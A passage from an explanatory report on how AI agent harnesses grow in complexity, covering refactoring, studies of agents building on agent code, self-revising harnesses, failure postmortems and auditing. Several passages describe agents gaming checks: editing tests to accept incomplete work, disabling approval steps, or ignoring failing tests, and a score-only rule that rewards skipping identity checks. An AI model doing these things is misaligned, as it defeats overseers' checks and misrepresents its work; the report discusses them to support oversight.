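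Parts can also depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a small model's harness that had both a ledger and a file of lessons. The ledger alone gave no clear improvement over the bare model, but the two together did, so a developer who tested only the ledger would have thrown away something useful.

Whether a part seems safe to remove also depends on the test tasks. In a harness for an even smaller model, removing the "exit gate", which controls when the agent may finish, made no difference on the tasks used during development. On new tasks, the score fell by 0.077, and the share of runs that delivered a result dropped from 88% to 73%.

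A benchmark may also not measure a part's value at all. Removing a harness's sandbox, for example, probably wouldn't change its SWE-bench score, because each task already runs in a disposable container.

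## Can developers or AI agents keep the growth in check?

Developers can simplify a system without waiting for a better model. Under Lehman's second law, complexity grows unless people work to reduce it, and they do this mainly by *refactoring*, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Suppose the retailer's program calculates the refund deadline in two places. If a programmer merges them, nothing changes for customers, but when the deadline moves from 30 days to 60, the staff will edit one number instead of two.

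### Why teams put off refactoring

Some of the best field evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits at Microsoft* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2014), which surveyed engineers, interviewed a team that had spent years restructuring Windows, and analysed the version history of Windows 7. The 5% of modules that received the most refactoring lost more of their dependencies on other modules than the rest did and improved more on several measures of complexity, but they also grew more. An earlier paper on the same project reported that defects after release fell in the modules the team had restructured. The team chose which modules to restructure, so some of the improvement may be due to that choice rather than to the restructuring.

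None of this shows how many hours the refactoring saved later. The closest evidence is the COBOL experiment, where programmers did the same maintenance tasks faster on a better-structured version of a system.

The Microsoft engineers also considered refactoring costly and risky, which helps explain why teams postpone it. The team pays now, and the benefit comes later, perhaps to other people. Roughly, refactoring is worth doing if

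n × s > c + p × f

where n is the number of later changes it will make easier, s the hours saved on each, c the hours the refactoring takes, p the chance that it breaks something, and f the hours needed to deal with the damage.

Suppose a cleanup takes a programmer 20 hours, has a 10% chance of causing a fault that takes another 30 hours to fix, and saves one hour on each later change. It breaks even after 23 changes, and a busy team may reasonably leave it for next year. If an agent does the work and a person spends only one hour on it, the cleanup breaks even after four changes. But if the agent breaks something half the time, that rises to 16 changes. So the case for cleanup by agents depends on how often they break things as well as how much human time they save.

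### Agents building on agents' code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluation called CodeThread. The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then attempted each benchmark task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

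Patel and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the resolve rate was lower when the agent built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, and the average across all the shared tasks was about 5.5. However, they ran each attempt only once, and some of the samples were tiny. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on one benchmark comes from two tasks out of 16.

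The average drop was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring, although there were only 70 refactoring tasks. If the difference is real, agents have the most trouble with agent-written code when they refactor it.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through three tasks in a row. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks both from the code as the project's developers had left it and from the code as the agent itself had left it. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

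Agents solved 5.6 points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own work. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. It was much wider when Pan and colleagues also required all the tests from earlier tasks to pass:

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
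| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The whole gap comes from the first row. Part of the gap follows from the definition of success, since an agent that inherits a failing test must fix that test as well as do the new task to succeed. But agents in these cases also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often.

In one sequence, Claude Code with a DeepSeek model had to write a helper that reads a list of code changes from text. The helper lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed its tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text too. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code and used their method, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

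The 1.9% doesn't show that agents are unable to repair their mistakes, because the researchers hid the tests and didn't tell the agents that anything was wrong or ask them to fix it. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. A real team would probably notice that a feature was missing before asking for the next one.

### Why complexity scores missed the problem

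Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded when it started from one version of the inherited code and failed when it started from the other. They compared the two versions' length, branching, nesting and volume of code. None of these measures helped predict which version the agent would succeed with.

Differences in how the two versions handled bad input and errors were a better guide. When the versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human one would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. Suppose a human writes a function that stops with an error if an order doesn't exist, while an agent's version returns a blank. Both functions have the same number of lines and branches, and both pass every test that uses a real order. Later, someone adds a refund tool that treats a blank as an order worth nothing. A complexity score can't detect this difference because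 it measures how code is structured, not what it does.

Even so, these differences explain only a small part of the gap. A language model that traced the failures linked about a fifth of them directly to changed input or error handling, and Patel and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of most of the rest.

Pan and colleagues likewise found that none of the six properties they measured, including the size and complexity of the agent's earlier change, predicted whether that change would get in the way of the next task. However, the study had only 36 such cases among the code that passed its earlier tests, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

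The two studies seem to disagree about agent code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues found that it made later tasks harder, while Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. But Pan and colleagues' results for the new task alone are consistent with a disadvantage of up to 4 points, so the true difference may be small. The second task in CodeThread also always involved functions the agent had rewritten, whereas more than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier ones.

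Neither study can rule out slow decay. The typical change in SWE-Maintain was 17 lines long, in a project of fewer than 2,000 lines, and three such changes are unlikely to produce the kind of tangle that built up in the telephone system over years. Both studies also tested only whether agents could build on the code, so a person might find the same code harder or easier to work with.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

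*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines changes in open-source projects over months. It compares 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to 1,380 matched projects that had not. The study dates each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted Cursor with the change in projects that didn't over the same months. If adopters' code became 30% more complex while the other projects' code became 10% more complex, the estimated effect of Cursor would be roughly 20 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor. The assumption is more plausible because the two groups followed similar paths before adoption.

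| Outcome | Estimated change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |
| Total complexity of the code | +42% |

The gain in speed was clear only in the first two months, while the rise in warnings and complexity lasted. But total complexity tends to rise with the amount of code, as it did in Linux. In a second model that accounted more fully for changes in code size, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9%. The paper also reports its main estimate inconsistently, as 42% in the results and 25% in the discussion.

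He et al. estimate that higher complexity slows later work, but that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why the gain disappeared so quickly. They suspect many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool, but they can't confirm this from their data.

Most of those adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025, and the tools have changed a lot since then. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar method to study agents that submit whole changes on their own, and found much the same rise in complexity, 39%.

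*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that complexity rose by 53% after adoption in projects with only basic configuration for their agents, and by 27% in those with more developed configuration. Teams that write careful instructions may also be more careful in other ways, so the instructions may not be what caused the difference. The choice of agent may matter too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by Codex, 11.5% of those written by people, and 14.5% of those written by Devin, another agent. People may give different agents different kinds of work, which would explain some of the difference.

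### From Friday cleanups to daily ones

A team at OpenAI has tried having agents do the cleanup. In *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world*, OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes a product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and several hundred internal users. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

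Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, so the bad ones spread. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up.

They then wrote down a set of rules, such as using shared helper code instead of writing new versions. Codex now regularly scans for violations, grades each part of the product and proposes small repairs. According to Lopopolo, a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Other automatic checks stop code in one layer of the product from depending on layers it shouldn't use, which limits coupling much as Stevens and colleagues recommended. Another recurring task looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

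This is the best example so far of agents making cleanup easier to keep up with. The team can clean up a little every day, before bad patterns spread, and no longer has to give up a day of feature work. But Lopopolo gives no figures from before and after the new system for complexity, faults or the time changes took. A reviewer can confirm in one minute that a repair looks sensible, but probably not that it leaves every behaviour intact. The team also had unusual access to the people who make Codex. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a product written entirely by agents will hold together over years.

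Larger repairs are harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

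Those categories don't include refactoring, but restructuring a harness is probably more like writing serving code than watching a training run. If so, a person would still have to step in most of the time on a big restructuring, though that may soon change if the rates keep rising this fast.

### Harnesses that revise themselves

Some researchers have gone further and let agents rewrite the harness itself. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a harness that had a single tool, for running shell commands, and improved it over ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Each round had five main steps:

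1. The agent attempts every task at least twice with the current harness.
2. The system checks whether the previous round's edits did what they were supposed to, and undoes those that didn't.
3. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why attempts failed or succeeded.
4. A third agent edits the harness, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break.
5. The system saves the new version, so that it can undo any edit later.

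At the end, the system returns the version with the highest success rate. After about 32 hours, that rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, with GPT-5.4 as the model throughout.

The third agent was much better at predicting improvements than damage. It predicted 51% of the tasks that were newly solved in the next round, but only 11% of those that newly failed. Predicting damage matters more for an agent that tidies a harness, because tidying shouldn't break anything.

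Lin and colleagues also applied each group of changes to the original harness separately. "Middleware" here means code that runs between the model's actions, for example to force a final check.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
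| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

On the hard tasks, the new memory scored 10 points higher alone than with all the other new parts added. Several of those parts prompted the model to check its work, and the repeated checks used up its time. The system kept them all because most tasks were of medium difficulty, and the full set did best on those. The shell tool had also grown to 1,364 lines.

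The selection rule is simple. A new version H′ replaces the best one so far, H, only if

P(H′) > P(H)

where P is the share of attempts that succeed. Nothing else counts. Imagine the retailer used this rule on an agent that handles 80 out of 100 test requests correctly:

| Proposed change | Requests handled | Effect that no test measures | Replaces the best version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the identity check if the customer seems sure | 83 | Strangers can change addresses | Yes |
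| Merge twelve exceptions into one returns policy | 80 | The next change is easier | No |

The first change scores higher because the agent no longer turns away customers who can't find their order number. The rule therefore selects it over the cleanup, though nobody at the retailer would make that choice.

Properties that the rule doesn't reward, such as token use, don't have to get worse. On SWE-bench Verified, which the system hadn't trained on, the new harness used 12% fewer tokens than the original. But its success rate was only 0.4 points higher there, compared with 7.3 points on the benchmark used to select it. The harness also improved other models' results by 2 to 10 points, but those tests reused the 89 tasks from the selection benchmark.

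Lin and colleagues guarded against the most obvious forms of cheating by preventing the agent from changing the tests, the model or the settings for how long the model reasons. They acknowledge that their system doesn't yet fully handle long-term cleanup of the harness. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tries to avoid fitting the harness too closely to its test tasks by restricting what the agent may edit, and it improves different kinds of components separately before combining them.

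### What agents would need to clean up safely

A cleanup agent most needs tests that show what the system already does. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests from all earlier tasks after every change, and letting the agent see them so it can repair a failure before other work builds on it. For a harness, some of these tests must run the whole agent, because ordinary tests missed the jumps in Qwen Code's token use.

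The rule for accepting changes would also have to reward removal. For example, it could accept a smaller version whenever its score isn't noticeably lower. But if the test can't detect a one-point loss, ten cleanups could lower the score by ten points without anyone noticing. Developers can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one just before it.

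Some requirements shouldn't go into the score, because a gain elsewhere could then outweigh them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that developers should treat an automatic change to a harness like a change to safety-critical software. It calls for tests that the editing agent hasn't seen, safety conditions that must always hold, a trial with a few users first, and a way to undo the change. Recording reasons would also help, as it did in Chakrabarti's experiment, especially for rules that matter too rarely to appear in any test.

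Agents can write many of these tests, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in its test. Someone who knows the business still has to decide what must never change. At the retailer, that means writing a test in which a stranger asks to change a customer's address, and rejecting any cleanup that lets the stranger succeed.

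## How do failures change as an agent system is extended?

A test in which a stranger asks to change an address checks one rule. Failures are harder to test for when each part works on its own and the problem comes from how the parts combine.

The formula that gave the retailer's 630 pairs of rules, n(n − 1)/2, gives 45 pairs for 10 parts and 780 for 40. The eleventh part adds 10 new pairs and the forty-first adds 40, so a developer who adds one similar part each month has more pairs to check each time. Some failures occur only when three parts interact, and the number of possible groups of three rises from 120 with 10 parts to 9,880 with 40.

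Good design keeps most of these combinations from mattering. Suppose a programmer divides 40 parts into eight groups of five, and each group connects to the others only through one agreed interface. There are 10 pairs inside each group, or 80 in all, and 28 pairs of groups, so the programmer has 108 connections to think about instead of 780. Linux could add thousands of device drivers for much the same reason.

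This works only if the boundaries hold. If every part can read and change the same data, all 780 pairs matter again. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know how many of them a change can affect.

### Accidents that need several faults

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other readings made the operators think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

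Perrow thought two properties made accidents like this likely. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. (Stevens and colleagues used "coupling" differently, for the strength of a connection between modules.) When a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare. He also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions.

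The main criticism of the theory is that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or tight coupling. People can easily attribute both to a system after it has failed, which makes the theory hard to refute, like Lehman's second law. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, argued that the theory explains few real accidents and that most have more ordinary causes, such as managers ignoring warnings. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organisations that ran complex, fast-moving systems for years with very few accidents.

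### Change as a warning sign

Change is easier to measure than complexity. *Code churn* is the amount of code added, changed or deleted between two versions. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack to see whether churn predicted defects.

The raw amount of churn was a poor predictor, but churn relative to a component's size and to the time over which it changed was much better. For example, 200 changed lines are a bigger warning in a component of 400 lines than in one of 20,000. With these relative measures, Nagappan and Ball distinguished fault-prone components from others with 89% accuracy. This agrees with what Eick and colleagues found in the telephone system, and it has the same weakness, since programmers may change a component often because it was already troublesome.

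The vendors' instructions that Paixão and colleagues tracked had high churn but grew little. Whether churn predicts faults in prose, as it does in code, still needs testing. If it does, net growth greatly understates the risk.

### How Knight Capital revived its old code

Old code that nobody touches is usually fairly safe, but it can become dangerous when people change the system around it. The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the history in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

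Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had an old feature called Power Peg.

| When | What Knight did | What this left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but kept the code on its servers | Old code that could still run |
| 2005 | Moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, without retesting Power Peg | Old code that no longer knew when to stop |
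| July 2012 | Wrote a new feature that reused the flag for switching on Power Peg | A flag with two meanings |
| Late July 2012 | Copied the new feature to seven of eight servers | One server where the flag still started Power Peg |

When the market opened, 212 customer orders carrying the flag triggered Power Peg. The router sent millions of smaller orders because it received no signal that the original orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares.

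Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is normally a sensible first step, but here it caused Power Peg to start on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read messages of that type.

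The case partly fits Perrow's account. Four separate steps, spread over nine years, combined to cause the failure, and the router worked too fast for people to understand it in time. But the SEC blamed missing controls. A second technician could have spotted the forgotten server, and the router had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Hopkins would see this as an accident with ordinary causes. It also took only one forgotten feature, which staff could have deleted in 2003, rather than a large system.

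Something similar could happen in an agent without anyone reusing a flag. Suppose the retailer once ran a "price promise", which refunded the difference if a customer found an item cheaper elsewhere. The offer ended, but the rule stayed in the agent's instructions. Two years later the marketing team gives the same name to a loyalty scheme. Customers ask about it, and the agent starts offering refunds.

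### Changing anything changes everything

Machine-learning systems have a further problem, which is that no input is really independent of the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) called this principle "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Suppose a shop trains a model to predict returns from an item's price, size and delivery time. If the shop starts recording delivery times differently and retrains the model, the weight the model gives to price and size may change as well, because it learns all three together.

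Agent developers don't usually retrain the model when they edit its instructions, so the principle doesn't carry over exactly. But the model reads all the instructions together, so any edit could affect any request, though most probably change very little.

Programming languages give programmers ways to limit what a change affects. Code outside a function can't normally read the variables inside it. A compiler can reject a call that passes the wrong kind of data, and a programmer can search for every place that uses a function. An instruction such as "keep replies short" has no list of places where it applies. Staff who add it to shorten greetings may find that the agent now also leaves the deadline out of its explanations of refunds.

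Headings can show the model where a rule is meant to apply, but they don't enforce that limit. Subagents and rules that load only when needed come closer to enforcing it, because text the model never receives can't affect its answer.

### Conflicting instructions in three coding agents

*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) looked for conflicts in the system prompts of Claude Code (1,490 lines), Codex (298 lines) and Gemini CLI (245 lines).

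Mason first divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and looked for five kinds of problem, such as one block requiring what another forbids. Looking for all five in every combination of blocks would have taken about 15,680 checks. Mason kept only the pairs that dealt with the same subject and could conflict in the relevant way, which left 100 to 200 worth examining.

This part of the analysis found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, all about a to-do list tool. The general instructions required the model to always use it, while those for saving code and opening pull requests prohibited it. Another 13 were overlaps, where the prompt stated the same rule two or three times in slightly different words. For instance, the rule to read a file before editing it appeared in three places. The copies agreed, but a developer could easily change one and miss the others. According to Mason,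 an ordinary program could have caught 20 of the 21 problems, though someone would first have to label the blocks.

Mason then had a series of language models read each prompt and report anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for $0.27. These findings are much less reliable. In corrections published in October 2026, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded whether each one was right. The models couldn't confirm one another's findings either, because they had been instructed not to repeat earlier ones.

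Claude Code's prompt is five or six times as long as those of Codex and Gemini CLI, and the first model to read each prompt reported about twice as many findings for Claude Code (21) as for Codex (10) or Gemini CLI (12). This comparison is rough because a different model read Claude Code's prompt first. The total findings, 116 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex and 21 for Gemini CLI, don't show that longer prompts have disproportionately more conflicts, because ten models read Claude Code's prompt and only two or three read each of the others.

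One finding involved two parts of Gemini CLI that each seemed to work, one that saves user preferences and one that compresses conversations. When a conversation gets too long, the harness has the model compress it into a summary with fixed fields, none of which holds the preferences a user has asked the agent to save. Mason concluded that compression must delete these preferences, but did not run the agent to check. They would survive if the harness also loaded them from somewhere else. Mason treats a bug fix by Google as confirmation, but the fix was for a different fault, in which compression got stuck in a loop.

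The whole study has the same limitation, since it examined prompts and not behaviour. A model may well treat "never use the to-do list when saving code" as an exception to the general rule, as most people would. Mason also attributes the contradictions to separate teams adding text without checking it together, which is plausible but inferred from the wording.

### What users reported as bugs

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined 3,864 bugs in the same three agents, using reports that developers had closed by 12 December 2025. They removed duplicates and reports caused by users' own mistakes, then read each report's description and discussion to classify the cause.

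| Cause | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Connections to outside services and their interfaces | 21.4% |
| Configuration and setup | 15.9% |
| User interaction and display | 11.1% |
| Differences between operating systems, terminals and other environments | 10.5% |
| The model's behaviour | 10.0% |
| All other causes | 31.1% |

The first, second and fourth rows together account for nearly half the bugs. Most of these bugs involved the harness's interaction with something external, such as a login service or an unfamiliar version of an operating system. This supports the idea that connections cause many of the failures, and it suggests that developers should check these connections before blaming the model.

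The reported share of bugs caused by the model is probably too low, however, because Zhang and colleagues generally counted a wrong answer as a bug only if the agent gave it consistently. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, such as the lost facts in the memory experiments. Errors in compressing a conversation accounted for only 1% of the bugs.

The study doesn't show whether such failures become more common as an agent grows. It reports totals for each tool but doesn't track them across versions, and its categories don't record whether a recent change introduced the bug. One symptom category directly concerns accretion. It covers configuration files that had grown or become corrupted until they caused trouble, and it contains 19 bugs, or 0.5% of the total.

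### When Claude got worse in 2025

Anthropic has twice publicly explained why users found that Claude was getting worse. These accounts are more informative about interactions than the bug counts are, because they trace the failures to particular changes.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs in the systems that ran Claude's models in August and early September 2025. Two of them became serious because of a second change.

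On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version with a longer context window. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

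The other case began with a workaround that engineers added in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

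Knight got into trouble by leaving old code in place and Anthropic by removing some of its own, so a rule of always deleting old parts, or of always keeping them, would have failed in one of the two cases.

The third bug was simpler. A configuration mistake occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Diagnosis was slow partly because each bug affected different models and platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described three. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that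 Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so engineers must check each infrastructure change on all three.

None of these bugs was in a harness, so developers who built on Claude could not have fixed them.

### When Claude Code got worse in 2026

The faults behind the second decline were in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes:

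| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default level of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| Limit the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy | One coding-quality evaluation fell by 3% |

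The first change worked as designed, but Anthropic later decided it was the wrong trade-off. The second had a bug that made Claude continue a task without remembering why it had chosen its earlier steps. Automated tests didn't catch this bug, just as they hadn't caught the jumps in Qwen Code's token use. Human reviewers and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily, didn't catch it either.

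Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change is close to what Sculley and colleagues had in mind. It told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. The instruction was only about length, but together with other prompt changes it made Claude worse at coding. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Engineers found the effect only when they ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Anthropic had written the instruction for Opus 4.7, but the older Opus 4.6 also did worse with it.

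The three changes mostly didn't interact, but two overlapped and the third came days later, which was enough to cause confusion. When Anthropic restored the higher level of reasoning on 7 April, for example, the bug that cleared old reasoning remained for three more days. An engineer who saw complaints continue might have concluded that the level of reasoning had never been the problem.

Anthropic now plans to test every prompt change on each model separately, and to show model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. This should stop a fix for one model from harming another, but it also creates more versions of the prompt to maintain.

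Better models may also help with diagnosis. When Anthropic later asked Claude to review the change that contained the clearing bug, Opus 4.7, given access to the related code, found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was one bug that the engineers already knew about, so the result is only weak evidence of what routine reviews might catch.

### Which of these failures have happened in AI systems?

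| Predicted failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An instruction harms work it wasn't about | Observed with Claude Code's limit on reply length |
| A routine change magnifies an existing fault | Observed when Anthropic redistributed traffic |
| Removing a workaround exposes another fault | Observed in the software that runs Claude |
| Overlapping faults slow down diagnosis | Observed in both of Anthropic's postmortems |
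| Instructions contradict one another | Observed in prompts, but Mason did not test the effect on behaviour |
| A later change revives a forgotten instruction or tool | Conjecture for agents, by analogy with Knight Capital |
| Small faults in a harness combine into a sudden, very large loss | Conjecture for agents, by analogy with Knight Capital |
| Failures from interactions increase faster than the number of parts | Conjecture |

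The last row matters most for the comparison with old software, but counting pairs can't settle it. If developers divide a growing agent into better-separated parts or test it more thoroughly, failures could rise more slowly than the number of parts. To find out, researchers would have to follow one agent through many versions and record how many parts each failure involved.

Most of the observed cases come from Anthropic, which chose to publish its investigations. These cases show that the failures happen, but not how common they are or whether other companies' agents have more of them.

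## Can an auditor still find out what a growing agent system does and why?

When an agent refunds the wrong customer or deletes the wrong folder, an auditor has to work out what happened. The auditor might be a regulator, a customer's security team or one of the developers. They must be able to establish exactly what was running, reconstruct what it did, and learn why people built it that way.

Ordinary software doesn't guarantee any of these. Knight Capital's staff didn't realise that one of their eight servers was running different code from the rest. But programmers have spent decades developing version histories, logs and tests that help. Only some of these work as well for agents.

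### What was running

A version history gives every saved state of a program's code its own identifier. With a *reproducible build*, an auditor can recompile the source code and check that the result is byte-for-byte identical to the program that ran.

For an agent, the release number identifies only the harness. The auditor also needs to know the model version, the instruction stack, the context files, the skills, the connected tool servers and the contents of the memory store. Suppose two of the retailer's programmers, Priya and Tom, use the same coding agent:

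| Part | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Harness release | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Model | One she chose in March | The vendor's current default |
| Instruction stack | Version for the March model | Version for the newer model |
| Context files | The project's file | The project's file and his own |
| Skills | None | A release skill he copied in May |
| Tool servers | None | The order database |
| Memory | Empty | "Tests for refunds are unreliable" |

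Both ask the agent to fix a rounding error in refunds, and a test fails. Tom's agent may ignore the failure because of the note in its memory. If he reports that version 3.2 ignores failing tests, a developer who tries version 3.2 on a clean computer may find nothing wrong.

A single sentence of memory can change which sources appear first in a model's answers. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, had six models answer questions about the US midterm elections, with a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. When the memory included a sentence about the user liking a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

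The effect of a memory also depended on the model. Given a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. An auditor therefore needs to know which memory and which model were used together. Hagar wrote these memories and put them before every question, so a commercial product that retrieves memories selectively may behave differently.

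Even the recorded model name can be wrong. In *ScarfBench* (2026), a benchmark for moving Java programs between frameworks, the configuration for the Gemini runs named Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the script that started them requested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The script didn't specify a model for Codex, so the model used depended on the program or account settings. The auditor also has to trust the vendor about what ran under a given name, since outsiders can't rebuild a commercial model and compare the result. When Anthropic's systems misrouted requests in 2025, users couldn't see this directly.

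Software companies already use a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes extending it to models, prompts, memory and tool servers. The proposed list must include the model's version, but a record of the initial memory is optional, which seems a mistake given Hagar's results.

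An auditor also needs more than a list of installed skills, because a skill that sat unused in a folder can't explain a failure. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends recording which skills the harness showed to the model in a particular run and which ones it activated.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose keeping five records:

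- what the developer shipped in the release
- which parts anyone may change afterwards
- the configuration at the start of a run
- each important change during the run, with who requested and authorised it
- the configuration and outcome at the end

Records made during a run matter because agents can sometimes change their own settings. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then lets a new tool write files, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor on its own, but together they give the agent more power and fewer checks.

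They tried filling in their form for Claude Code from its public documentation. They found that Claude Code didn't itself record the configuration at the start or end of a run. It kept no dedicated record of changes made during a run, though an auditor could reconstruct some of them from session logs and file histories. The entry describes a release from September 2025, so it may be out of date. The scheme is a proposal, and they report no trial of it with auditors.

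Growth makes these records longer but not impractical. If users can switch 20 skills and tools on or off, there are 2²⁰ possible configurations, or about a million. Nobody could examine them all, but recording which one a user ran takes only 20 entries. The auditor also needs copies of the files themselves, because a hash (a short string computed from a file) can show that a context file changed but not what it used to contain.

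### What the agent did

An ordinary program's log contains whatever its programmers thought to record. If something is missing, an auditor can often run the program again with the same input and watch what it does.

An agent's log can be more complete. Everything the model receives passes through the harness, which can save it in an *execution trace*, along with the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. Hagar's software also saves which memories the agent used and which files it changed. A trace like this from Tom's computer would show that the model received the note about unreliable tests.

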